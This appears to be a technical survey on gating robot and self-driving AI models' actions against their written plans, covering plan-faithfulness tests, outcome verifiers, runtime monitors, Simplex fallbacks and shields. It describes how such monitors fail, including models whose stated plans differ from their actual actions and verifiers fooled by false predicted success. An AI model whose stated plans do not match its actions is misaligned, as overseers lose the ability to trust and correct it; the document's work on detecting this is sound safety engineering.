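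The evidence suggests that Alpamayo 1.5's text can change its speed, mainly when the images leave the right speed unclear. There is much less evidence about steering. A better steering test would be to insert "nudge left" and "nudge right" in the same scene and measure the sideways distance between the ends of the two paths. The road's curve would affect both paths equally, so it would cancel out.

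### A robot arm that moves, but not as planned

Karnik and colleagues also tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new plan before every ten movement commands. Of these plans, 81% included an intention to grasp or release something. The researchers measured the gap between the gripper's fingers before and after each plan, and ignored changes of 2 mm or less.

The gripper moved as stated after 9.0% of these plans, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and didn't move noticeably after the other 76.1%. When the model wrote that it would release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

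The large share of cases without movement may not be failures, because ten commands cover a very short period and an arm that is about to "grasp the bowl" may still be on its way there. Timing could also explain some of the opposite movements, for example if the model wrote a plan to release the bowl on a plate while it was still picking the bowl up. Even so, when the gripper did move, it went in the stated direction only 37.5% of the time, so a consistency check on those words would do worse than guessing.

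They then replaced the plans in 100 simulated episodes:

| Plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct plan | 89% |
| Holding and not holding swapped | 87% |
| Objects swapped | 87% |
| Locations reversed | 88% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No plan | 91% |

None of the differences from the model's own plan was statistically significant. With only 100 episodes, a true change of up to about 10 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

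The text still had some influence, since the gripper commands differed from the originals in 19% to 27% of the action chunks where the plan had changed. But reversing the action in the plan changed fewer commands than inserting gibberish did, and no replacement detectably changed how closely the hand approached its target. As with ORION, the controller reacted to the text without following its meaning.

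Trinh and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of model. They used ten tasks that all start from the same scene, so only the words determine whether the robot should, say, turn on the stove or move the bowl. They gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, which made it fail most of the time. Inserting a correct plan while leaving the wrong instruction in place restored more than half of the lost success, which couldn't have happened if the controller had ignored the plan's meaning.

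The two results are compatible if the plan matters mainly when the robot can't get its goal from anywhere else. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the controller could follow it and ignore a bad plan. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the objects in the plan but kept the correct instruction, success fell by about 19 points on the tasks where words alone set the goal. On three other sets of tasks, it fell by only 3 to 6 points, which a test with 100 episodes could easily miss. The two studies also used different tasks and versions of the model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

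A test should withhold or change the user's instruction in some runs. Otherwise the controller may seem to follow its plan when it is actually following the instruction, or seem to ignore a plan that it would use if the instruction were missing.

### What the results mean for a gate

A gate can work even if the plan has no influence on the action, because it only compares the two. But the intervention test helps a designer predict how often the gate will step in and whether a new plan will help afterwards.

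| Result | Model | Consequence for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement, weak response to meaning | ORION and AutoVLA | The gate will rarely step in during ordinary driving, but writing a new plan may not change the next action |
| Response to meaning, uneven agreement | Alpamayo 1.5 | A new plan can change the car's speed, but so can a wrong one |
| Response to text, but not in the stated direction | DeepThinkVLA's gripper | The gate will block many useful movements |
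| Response to meaning when only words set the goal | DeepThinkVLA's choice of task | It makes more sense to check the object than each gripper movement |

ORION's text and path depend on the same images, so if the model overlooks a pedestrian, both may be wrong in the same way, and the gate will let the car continue. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane 10 to 20 m ahead, ORION mentioned them only 25% of the time, while its text and speed agreed 82% of the time. The gate would need a separate safety check with its own way of detecting people.

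Alpamayo 1.5 needs a check on the plan itself, because inserting a false plan can make the car hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. Its gate should also score speed and steering separately, because in a single score, good agreement on speed could offset poor agreement on steering.

If 81% of DeepThinkVLA's action chunks come with a plan to grasp or release, and the gripper moves the opposite way in 14.9% of those, a strict gate would block roughly 12% of all chunks, or three to four of the 30 chunks in a 300-command episode. Without a gate, the robot completed 79% of its tasks in the larger set of episodes that these figures come from, so many of the movements a gate would have blocked must have been part of successful attempts. A gate that also blocked the arm whenever the gripper failed to move as stated would stop the arm almost constantly.

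A designer could instead check whether the robot is approaching the right object, or wait for several chunks before judging whether it has grasped anything. The designer should first try either change on recorded runs to see how many successful attempts the gate would have interrupted.

A tester would need more than 800 separate episodes with each plan to reliably detect a fall in success from 86% to 81%, or fewer if every plan starts from the same set of situations. The results apply only to the version tested. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture but respond very differently to the same sentences, so a new release needs a new test before anyone reuses the old gate.

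## Checking actions against the plan before they run

A controller that often departs from its plan may still follow it some of the time, so the robot can generate several candidate actions and carry out one that fits the plan. SEAL, Wu and colleagues' version of this check, leaves the robot's model unchanged, so a designer can add it without retraining.

### How SEAL chooses an action

1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
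2. The same model generates ten candidate action sequences for that step. They differ because the model samples its actions at random.
3. A simulator runs each candidate in its own copy of the scene. The model needs fresh images to continue, so it generates a few commands, receives the simulated result and generates a few more, until it is ready to write a new step.
4. When a candidate finishes, GPT-4o receives the written step, an image of the table at the start of the task, and two images of the predicted end state, one from a fixed camera and one from the wrist. It answers whether the outcome fulfils the step.
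5. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

With $z$ for the plan and $o$ for the observations, as before, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H},\, z)\big]$$

$R_{\text{align}}$ is a score for how well the observations over the next $H$ moments fulfil the plan. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the actions the model might generate and the ways the world might respond. Wu and colleagues couldn't optimise this average directly because nobody has a formula for $R_{\text{align}}$, and ordinary training methods can't trace a physical result back through the simulator to the model's weights. They avoided both problems by generating candidate actions and asking GPT-4o about each one.

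The score depends on what happens, not on the motor commands. The commands for grasping the soup and the cream cheese may be almost identical if the two stand side by side. Two very different paths can also both end with the soup in the gripper. A vision-language model can also judge a picture of a gripper holding a can much more easily than a list of joint positions.

Some direct evidence supports checking predicted outcomes. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) compared two verifiers trained on the same candidates, one that scored the actions and one that scored their predicted results. Scoring the predicted results tended to give higher success rates across 420 simulated tasks, but the reason is unclear because the two verifiers also differed in structure.

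SEAL's verifier checks only the end state. A candidate that knocks over a glass on its way to the soup could pass, because the gripper ends up holding the right can. A designer who cares about the route needs to add a condition on the path, such as a corridor or a speed limit.

### Results when the prediction is perfect

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 50 trials per task. They trained the robot's model on three datasets of increasing size. The table's results for changed instructions and scenes come from the model trained on the most data.

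| Test | Success without SEAL | Success with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, small training set | 92% | 96% |
| Familiar tasks, medium training set | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar tasks, large training set | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations, small training set | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations, medium training set | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations, large training set | 38% | 53% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
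| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New camera viewpoint and background | 25% | 45% |

A new combination is a task such as putting the soup and the butter in the basket when the training data paired each with something else. The 15-point gain with the large training set is the best evidence for the method. With the small set there were only two such tasks, so the two-point drop could easily be due to chance.

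The gains varied widely between tasks. For "cream cheese and tomato sauce", success rose from 30% to 82%. For "milk and tomato sauce" it rose from 2% to 4%, and for "milk and butter" from 0% to 4%. SEAL can only choose among the actions the model proposes, so it helps most when the model already gets the task right fairly often.

Under the new viewpoint, SEAL did just over 17 points better than the next best method, an ordinary VLA that writes no plan. But on one of those tasks, putting a bowl in a drawer, the ordinary VLA succeeded 72% of the time. The reasoning model succeeded 2% of the time, and SEAL raised that only to 32%.

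SEAL had a large advantage in all these results because its predictions could not be wrong. Once a candidate passed, the software copied the end state of its simulation into all the other copies and continued from there. The predicted outcome became the actual outcome, so the can never slipped in reality after staying put in the prediction.

Using a real robot would also involve a tradeoff that was not apparent in the simulation. Replaying the approved commands exactly would mean moving for several seconds without reacting to anything new, while letting the controller keep adjusting to new images would mean carrying out commands that the verifier never checked.

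### Predicting outcomes on a real robot

Wu and colleagues suggest that a real robot could use a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real scene, or a learned world model, which predicts what the cameras will see next from the current images and a set of proposed actions. They tested neither, and world models can show a task succeeding when it would fail, an error that matters a lot when checking actions before they run.

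*DreamTrue* (2026) gave world models 240 action sequences from four robot policies and asked people whether the predicted videos showed success. The baseline models often showed a completed task when the actual grasp had failed. A line fitted to their results implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Even a verifier that judged the videos perfectly would accept these failed action sequences, because the videos show success. Further training on what would have happened under different actions cut the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

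Long predictions are riskier than short ones. *WoVR* (2026) describes how small errors build up over a long imagined run until the model shows a success that never happened. To reduce this risk, it starts predictions close to the moments that matter, such as just before a grasp. This favours checking a robot's actions in short steps.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a similar check on a real arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. A world model predicted the result of each of ten candidate actions, and a language model described each result. A second language model then chose the description that fitted the user's request or reported that none did. With clear requests, success rose from 35% to 80%. The check compared predicted outcomes with the user's request rather than with a plan the robot had written, but the same method would work for either.

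With vague requests, such as "tidy this up", the verifier chose an action that failed in 8 of 20 trials. Yuan and colleagues then used labelled examples to set a threshold for the verifier's confidence, below which the robot could ask a question instead of acting. That cut the failures to 2 of 20. Setting the threshold this way assumes that the world model's predictions are right.

Whether a check is worth having can depend on the world model it uses. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) tested how well two world models ranked possible plans in 42 real scenes with coloured blocks. Given the raw camera image, the better model ranked a correct plan first in 71% of scenes and the weaker one in 24%, where guessing would give 6%. When software first redrew each scene in the style of the training images, the figures rose to 98% and 71%.

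They also ran both on a real arm, checking whole plans against the user's goal. With the weaker model, 38% of the plans never passed the check, and the arm carried them out anyway. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for those that had passed. With only 60 runs in total, the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that plans that passed were more likely to succeed.

With the better model, the planner succeeded 83% of the time with the check and 53% without it. Better plans can explain only about 7 of those 30 percentage points, because the unchecked planner's plans were already correct 93% of the time. The rest came from fewer errors in grasping and placing, even though the arm used the same skills in both cases. Luck may have played a part, since each task had only ten runs.

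### How often an accepted action is right

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. That sounds reliable, but how far to trust a pass also depends on how many of the candidates were right to begin with. Write $p$ for the share of candidates that are right, $\tau$ for the share of right ones the verifier accepts, and $f$ for the share of wrong ones it accepts. The share of all candidates that pass is $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, and the share of accepted candidates that are right is

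$$\frac{\tau p}{s}$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that with $K$ independent candidates, the chance of ending up with a right one is this share multiplied by the chance that at least one candidate passes:

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^K\big)$$

The table applies this to ten candidates. The values of $p$ are invented, with 40% for a familiar situation and 2% for an unfamiliar one.

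| | 40% of candidates right | 2% of candidates right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted candidates that are right | 86% | 16% |
| No candidate passes | 0.4% | 29% |
| Robot carries out a right action | 85% | 11% |
| Robot carries out a wrong action | 14% | 60% |

In the familiar situation, the check raises the success rate from 40% to 85%. It also helps in the unfamiliar one, where the success rate would otherwise be 2%. But wrong candidates are so common there that, although the verifier rejects most of them, those that pass still outnumber the right ones that pass by more than five to one. An overseer who has learned on familiar tasks that approved actions usually work would trust them far too much on unfamiliar ones.

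The 29% is arguably the best part of the unfamiliar column. In those cases the check either correctly found no action worth taking or, at worst, missed a rare good candidate, and the robot can use its fallback.

Generating more candidates makes this worse, mostly by turning refusals into mistakes. With 50 candidates instead of 10 in the unfamiliar situation, the robot would carry out a right action 15% of the time and a wrong one 84% of the time, and would almost never refuse to act. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar problem in programs written by language models. When wrong answers were penalized, further attempts soon stopped helping and could do harm.

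A designer can get more information from the same ten candidates by counting how many pass. About four should pass in the familiar situation and about one in the unfamiliar situation. If the robot acts only when at least three pass, it will go ahead in 86% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones. However, it must wait for all ten results, while SEAL acts on the first candidate that passes.

A pass is weaker evidence that an action is right when it follows many rejections. Suppose half of a robot's situations are familiar and half unfamiliar. If the first candidate action passes, it is right 71% of the time. If nine fail and the tenth passes, the tenth is right only 21% of the time, because a long run of rejections suggests that the situation is unfamiliar. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that answers to mathematics problems were also more often wrong when they passed only after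 many attempts.

The length of what the robot checks also matters. If each of five steps goes right 40% of the time, all five go right in only 1% of attempts, which is worse than the unfamiliar case above. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) likewise treats success on long tasks as rare, and as a reason to break them into parts. SEAL does this by checking one written step at a time.

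### Why real candidates and verifiers do worse

These calculations assume that each candidate has an independent chance of being right. Real candidates come from the same model and the same scene, so they tend to fail together. Without a check, Yuan and colleagues' arm succeeded in 35% of trials with clear requests. If each candidate independently had a 35% chance of being right, all ten would be wrong in about 1% of scenes. But in 10 of 40 scenes, none of the candidates for placing the cup was right.

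Verifiers' mistakes are also correlated. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. If GPT-4o mistakes a box for the soup, it may accept every candidate that grasps that box, and the rule about three passes won't help.

The assumed rates of 90% and 10% may also be generous. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. Models were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures they identified correctly. The assumed verifier would score 0.90, but the best model scored 0.77, and GPT-4o, which SEAL uses as its verifier, scored 0.69.

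Models trained for a narrower job can do better at it. *Guardian* (2025) describes a verifier that recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones in its developers' tests, though it scored only 0.63 in FailBench. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings from a single type of robot. The table shows what these figures would mean for a gate, assuming for GPT-4o and RoboJev that errors in both directions are equally common.

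| Verifier | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Accepted ones right, if 40% of candidates are | Accepted ones right, if 2% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above | 90% | 10% | 86% | 16% |
| Guardian, developers' tests | 91% | 24% | 72% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, FailBench | 69% | 31% | 60% | 4% |
| RoboJev, one type of robot | 95% | 5% | 93% | 29% |

GPT-4o probably did better than this in SEAL, where it often had to tell whether the gripper held the right object. FailBench includes fine assembly work, on which no model scored above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models judge well when an object's movement shows whether the action succeeded, but do little better than chance when success depends on contact. The 13 models also didn't include today's strongest. Still, Wu and colleagues noticed the same weakness in GPT-4o, which sometimes misjudged whether the gripper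 was touching an object, especially when something blocked the view.

Navasardyan and colleagues studied one model's reasoning and found that it tended to answer "success" when the images were unclear. For a gate, this is the more harmful kind of error because it can let a bad action run. Cropping the images to the area that determines the answer is an easy improvement, and it raised the best model's score by about two points.

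Prediction errors add to the verifier's own errors. Suppose the world model predicts success for 9% of wrong candidates, and the verifier accepts 10% of those correctly predicted to fail. Together, they let through about 17% of wrong candidates. If 2% of all candidates are right, the prediction errors reduce the share of accepted candidates that are right from 16% to about 10%.

A designer should therefore measure these rates on the robot itself, using the world model and verifier that will run in the gate. People would label a few hundred candidates for each kind of step, including steps in unfamiliar surroundings. An average across all of them would hide the cases where the check is weakest.

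### Checking before the movement or during it

A check before the movement can't detect something that goes wrong afterwards. If the can slips from the gripper halfway to the basket, the robot may carry out the rest of an approved sequence with nothing in its hand.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this kind of check. While a simulated robot moves, a world model repeatedly predicts what the cameras should show over the next few moments, given the remaining commands. Software compares each prediction with the actual image. A single mismatch could come from a shadow or a hand passing the lens, so the monitor looks for differences that last or grow. When they cross a threshold, the robot's model rewrites the remaining commands.

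The predictions have to take the commands into account. When set to raise false alarms in 5% of runs, the monitor caught 78% of failures in time. A version given the images but not the commands caught 49%, presumably because it is hard to tell a can that the arm is lowering from one that is falling. In household tasks, the full system succeeded 36.1% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a robot that replanned about as often but at regular intervals. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference, and the rest came from how the system rewrote the commands and from a memory of earlier progress.

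*When to Trust Imagination* (2026) uses a similar comparison to decide how much of a planned movement the robot should finish before it plans again.

A monitor of this kind checks whether the movement matches the prediction, not whether it fits the plan. If the world model predicts that the arm will reach for the cream cheese and it does, the monitor will raise no alarm, even if the plan called for the soup. The gate can compare the predicted outcome with the plan before the robot moves, and the monitor can then compare the camera images with the same prediction. If the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper would be holding the soup, the monitor may notice as soon as the real gripper comes up empty.

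A monitor may still detect a problem too late to help. If a can slips, the arm can pick it up again, but it can't save a glass that is already falling off the table.

### Scoring actions without a plan

Other verifiers evaluate actions without using a stated plan. The one trained in *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes the user's instruction, the images, the robot's joint positions and a chunk of five commands, and estimates whether the chunk is worth carrying out.

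Its training labels come from a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward the robot can expect from a given situation. A chunk's label depends on its advantage, which is roughly

$$A = \text{reward during the chunk} + \gamma^5\, V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before})$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, slightly discounts the future. A chunk that brings the gripper closer to a secure grasp has a positive advantage. If the robot collides with something or drops an object during the chunk, the value afterwards counts as zero. Chunks shortly before a failure get a penalty too, since the mistake often comes earlier than the crash.

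In tests, Pre-VLA let through 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. These error rates are lower than those in the worked example, but "invalid" here means that the critic gave the chunk a low score, not that the chunk made the task fail. When a chunk fails the check, the robot's model generates another, up to five in all. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, while choosing among five chunks at random did not consistently improve it.

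Pre-VLA's results also depended on the base model. It raised the base model's success rate from 72% to 81% on one set and from 1% to 4% on another. Pre-VLA cannot stop the robot from acting, because if all five action chunks fail its check, the robot still carries out the one with the highest predicted advantage.

Two related systems also work without predicting an outcome. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a verifier trained on whether past attempts eventually succeeded. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a system that scores how well an action fits the user's instruction and several rewordings of it.

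Learned scores can fail on tasks unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with V-GPS, which picks the chunk rated highest by a critic trained on recorded demonstrations. On new combinations, V-GPS left the success rate of the model it steered at 16%, while SEAL raised its own model's rate of 38% by 15 percentage points. The V-GPS critic kept giving estimates that showed progress when the robot was making none.

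The three kinds of check catch different errors. Suppose the user has asked the robot to put the soup and the butter in the basket, and the current step is "pick up the soup".

| What happens | Outcome checked against the plan beforehand | Camera compared with the prediction | Action scored without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches for the cream cheese | Should catch it | Misses it if the arm moves as predicted | Should catch it |
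| The arm reaches for the butter first | Should catch it | Misses it if the arm moves as predicted | Probably lets it through |
| The soup slips out after a good grasp | Misses it | Should catch it | Misses it until the next chunk |

Suppose a robot's stated plan is "pick up the soup," but its arm is about to pick up the butter first. Doing so does no harm to the task, so a verifier that checks only for progress would allow it. But if someone has read the plan on the screen and is reaching over to straighten the butter, it matters a great deal that the arm follows the plan. If nobody relies on the plan, blocking the movement only discards a good action.

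## Choosing what the robot does when the check fails

After a gate rejects an action, the robot still has to do something. An arm can often hold still while its model generates another action, but a car at 10 m/s travels another metre every tenth of a second. Some systems, such as Pre-VLA, have no alternative ready and carry out a rejected action anyway.

How much time the robot has depends on which check failed. Reaching for the cream cheese fails the consistency check but endangers nobody, so the robot can take a few seconds to find a better action. An action that fails a safety check may leave it only a fraction of a second to respond. Engineers have worked on this urgent case for much longer than the slower one.

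### Switching to a controller that engineers have verified

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade factory and defence computers while they were running. Reliable systems usually ran several copies of a program and followed the majority. Upgrading a minority of the copies therefore had no effect, while a bug in an upgrade to the majority could bring down the whole system.

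Their solution was to run two different controllers that don't have to agree, as long as both meet the same basic requirements. They compared this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which keep passengers alive without doing everything the pressurised cabin does.

In a Simplex system, a capable controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. The backup is a simpler, less capable controller that engineers have verified. A monitor switches between them using the set of recoverable states, from which the verified controller can still bring the machine to safety.

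*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains this kind of fallback with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program might have bugs and a slow one is proven correct. A computer can run the fast program, check that the list is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or the fast program takes too long.

Motor commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor therefore checks only whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state afterwards, and allows the command if it would. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a simpler controller, based on the Boeing 747's control laws, can handle.

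Under this rule, an arm may pick up the cream cheese because it can recover from doing so. A plan gate is stricter and would block the movement.

### Working out when to switch

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The verified controller brakes at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 s. The monitor runs every 0.1 s, and the capable controller could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² between checks. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking $b$, the car needs this distance to stop:

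$$D(v) = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, the car travels 2 m while reacting and 10 m while braking, or 12 m in total. The car is in a recoverable state as long as the gap is at least $D(v)$.

Switching at 12 m would be too late, because the monitor might last have checked when the gap was 12.5 m. It has to allow for the worst that the capable controller could do before the next check. With a cycle of $\Delta$ and a maximum acceleration of $a$, the capable controller may stay in charge only if

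$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + D(v + a\Delta)$$

During one cycle, the car could travel 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s. It would then need 2.04 m to react and 10.40 m to brake. The total is 13.45 m, so control must pass to the verified controller once the gap falls below about 13.5 m.

At a gap of 13 m, the car could still stop with a metre to spare if it switched to braking immediately. After one more cycle of acceleration, it would be 11.99 m away and need 12.44 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

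The calculation is correct only if its assumptions are. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 3 m/s², a car that follows the 13.5 m rule could hit the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s. If the car keeps accelerating until the brakes engage, the distance in the rule should be 14.3 m.

### From the equations to a real robot

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, found the same problem on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They used equations of motion to calculate where their verified controllers could recover, and had the monitor predict the robot's position one control cycle (0.05 s) ahead.

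The researchers then made the capable controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. On the real robot, looking one cycle ahead failed in every setup, and the robot strayed by 5 to 11 m. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays.

Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier. With ten cycles of lookahead, the real robot still crossed the 1 m limit three times, by up to 11 cm. With fifteen, it stayed within 0.69 m in every test. The researchers had to find this margin by experiment, so it has weaker support than the proof about the equations.

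In the final experiment, the system protected a neural network that had learned to steer from a person's driving. In three runs on an outdoor track, with a lookahead of twelve cycles, the robot stayed within 0.42 m of its path, and the verified controllers took over only about once per run. Each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

A robot arm that handles groceries is a harder case, because engineers can often verify a controller that holds the arm still but not one that finishes serving soup. The verified controller may therefore only be able to stop the arm.

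The simple, verified controller also has to keep working when the capable one fails. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one computer. A crash or cyberattack on the network's side should then leave the monitor and the simple controller running. The monitor can also switch to the simple controller when the network's output is late. A plan verifier needs the same isolation, and a missing result should count as a failed check.

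### Handing control back

If the monitor uses the same threshold for taking control and returning it, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Suppose a plan gate takes control whenever the verifier's score falls below 0.5. With scores of 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.49, control would switch at every check. Jäger and colleagues warn that rapid changes of command cause jerky movement and wear out motors. Nesti and colleagues say that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable.

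The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for keeping it. The gate could take over when the score falls below 0.5 and hand control back only after three scores in a row above 0.7. The delay should apply only to handing control back, because a delay in taking over would use up the safety margin. Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot is well inside the region where recovery is certain. They also let one verified controller replace another only if it recovers faster, which limits the number of switches in each recovery.

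Hysteresis doesn't prevent a slower loop. An arm may reach for the cream cheese, pause, get control back and reach for it again, because nothing on the table has changed. A designer should limit the number of attempts at each step and have the robot call a person when it reaches the limit.

### Shields

A shield also keeps the robot in states from which it can stay safe, but a program works out those states from a written rule, usually in linear temporal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to combine the rule with a simplified model of the environment to create a game that the robot plays against the environment. The robot wins if it never breaks the rule, whatever the environment does.

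Here is a small invented game. A floor has one-metre squares, and a robot approaches a person at 0, 1 or 2 squares per turn. It can change its speed by one each turn. The person can come up to one square closer per turn. The robot must be stationary whenever the person is within one square:

$$G\,(\text{gap} \le 1 \;\rightarrow\; \text{speed} = 0)$$

The program starts with every state that obeys the rule and removes those from which the environment can force a violation. Suppose the gap is 3 and the speed is 2. The robot hasn't broken the rule yet, but it can slow only to 1. If the person also steps forward, the gap shrinks to 1 while the robot is still moving. The program therefore removes the state with gap 3 and speed 2. It then looks for states that lead only to removed ones, removes those too, and repeats until it finds no more. The remaining states are called the winning region.

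The shield allows only actions that keep the robot in this region. At a gap of 6 and a speed of 1, the controller might try to speed up to 2. In the worst case, that leads to a gap of 3 and a speed of 2, so the shield blocks it and keeps the speed at 1. At a gap of 7, the shield allows the same action.

*TEMPEST* (2021), a tool for building shields, distinguishes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the controller has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Many VLAs generate a continuous movement instead of choosing from a list, so a post-shield will usually be easier to add.

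Some rules are impossible to enforce. For example, a robot can't guarantee that it will always stay two squares away from a person, because the person can back it into a wall. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) calls a rule realisable if some system can obey it whatever its inputs. A designer who finds that a rule isn't realisable has to weaken it, for instance by requiring only that the robot be stationary when someone is close.

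### What the guarantees cover

In this game, the proof assumes that the person moves at most one square per turn. If they run two squares, a robot at a gap of 4 and a speed of 2 will still be moving when the gap reaches 1, even though the shield has worked as designed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* builds this limit into the mathematics by counting as safe any state that results when the surroundings do something the model rules out, even if the robot has broken the rule.

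The guarantee also depends on the robot locating the person correctly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that sensor noise and vision errors can introduce mistakes into the list of objects that formal tools use. They propose that the vision software report when something is unknown, along with its confidence and evidence. A shield can then treat an unidentified object as a person.

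A learned verifier, such as GPT-4o in SEAL, comes with no guarantee, even a conditional one. A designer knows only how often it was wrong on past examples, and new scenes may be harder. But it can judge whether a picture shows soup or cream cheese, while a shield needs other software to identify the object. It therefore makes sense to use a learned verifier to check consistency with the plan, and a shield or Simplex monitor to enforce the fixed safety limits.

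### Combining the plan check with a safety check

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two gates. A decision gate examines the plan before the robot commits to it and can require a new plan or have the robot ask the user a question. It could reject a plan to hand someone a knife, which a collision detector would allow. Every motor command must then pass through an action gate, which checks it against physical limits and reacts fast enough to prevent a collision. It is a position paper, so it gives examples but no experiments.

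Neither gate checks whether the action matches the plan. To bind the controller, a designer can add a consistency check between them:

1. The plan gate decides whether the plan is acceptable.
2. The controller proposes an action.
3. The consistency check compares the action with the plan.
4. The action gate checks the action against the safety limits and sends it to the motors.

The action gate comes last so that it also covers any replacement action or fallback.

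Let $S$ be the set of safe actions and $C$ the set of actions consistent with the plan. The robot may take only actions in both sets, and

$$S \cap C \subseteq S$$

Adding the consistency check can't permit an action that the safety check would have blocked. This holds even if the designer exempts fallback actions from the consistency check, as long as every fallback is safe. If $S$ is the set of safe actions, $C$ the set of consistent actions, and $F$ the set of fallbacks, then $(S \cap C) \cup F$ is still inside $S$. The exemption is necessary because sometimes no action is both safe and consistent, and because a robot that brakes for a child may be lawfully departing from its plan.

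The proof fails if the plan can change the safety limits. For example, if the gate allows contact with a person whenever the plan includes "hand over the mug", a mistaken plan could make a dangerous action count as safe.

The proof also doesn't show that binding a robot to its plan reduces harm, because a false plan can still rule out braking when the safety check misses a pedestrian.

The action gate shouldn't wait for a slow plan verifier. In the driving example, adding 0.5 s to each monitor cycle for the verifier would raise the switching distance from 13.5 m to 21.1 m. Kim, Chen and colleagues suggest letting the action gate make cautious adjustments, such as slowing down, while the slower gate finishes.

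They also recommend that a gate share no weights or training data with the model it checks, because otherwise both may make the same mistakes. This is hard to do with commercial language models, which may have learned from the same sources.

Several cautious checks can also make a robot unable to act. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child enters the room. A rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes, still holding the pan. It would be better for the action gate to increase the minimum distance from the child from 0.3 m to 1 m, slow the robot down and send it to a counter further away. The robot should stop only if it can't keep that distance.

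### Comparing the fallbacks

The hot pan shows that stopping isn't always the safest option. These are the main fallbacks:

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resample: generate another action for the same plan | One reach goes to the cream cheese, but others may go to the soup | After many rejections, a pass is weaker evidence that the action is right |
| Replan: take new images and write a new plan | The can has moved, or every proposed action fails | The new plan may be wrong or may not change the action |
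| Ask: put a question to a person | There are two cans of soup, or the request is vague | Nobody answers, or people tire of the questions |
| Hold: keep the motors on and stay in position | The arm has clear space around it | The robot may be holding something dangerous |
| Stop: end the task until a person restarts it | A sensor or motor seems faulty | Cutting the power may drop a load, and a stopped car may block an ambulance |
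| Hand over: give control to a simple controller or a person | The robot keeps making mistakes or nears a safety limit | The simple controller may have too little room, and a person may need time to understand the scene |

The first three options take time, so the robot must have something safe to do while it waits. A designer can work out how long it has. In the driving example, a car holding 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m has about 0.65 s before the gap reaches 13.5 m. If each attempt at a new action takes half a second, the car has time for only one. If the gap is 14 m, it doesn't have time for any, so it should brake.

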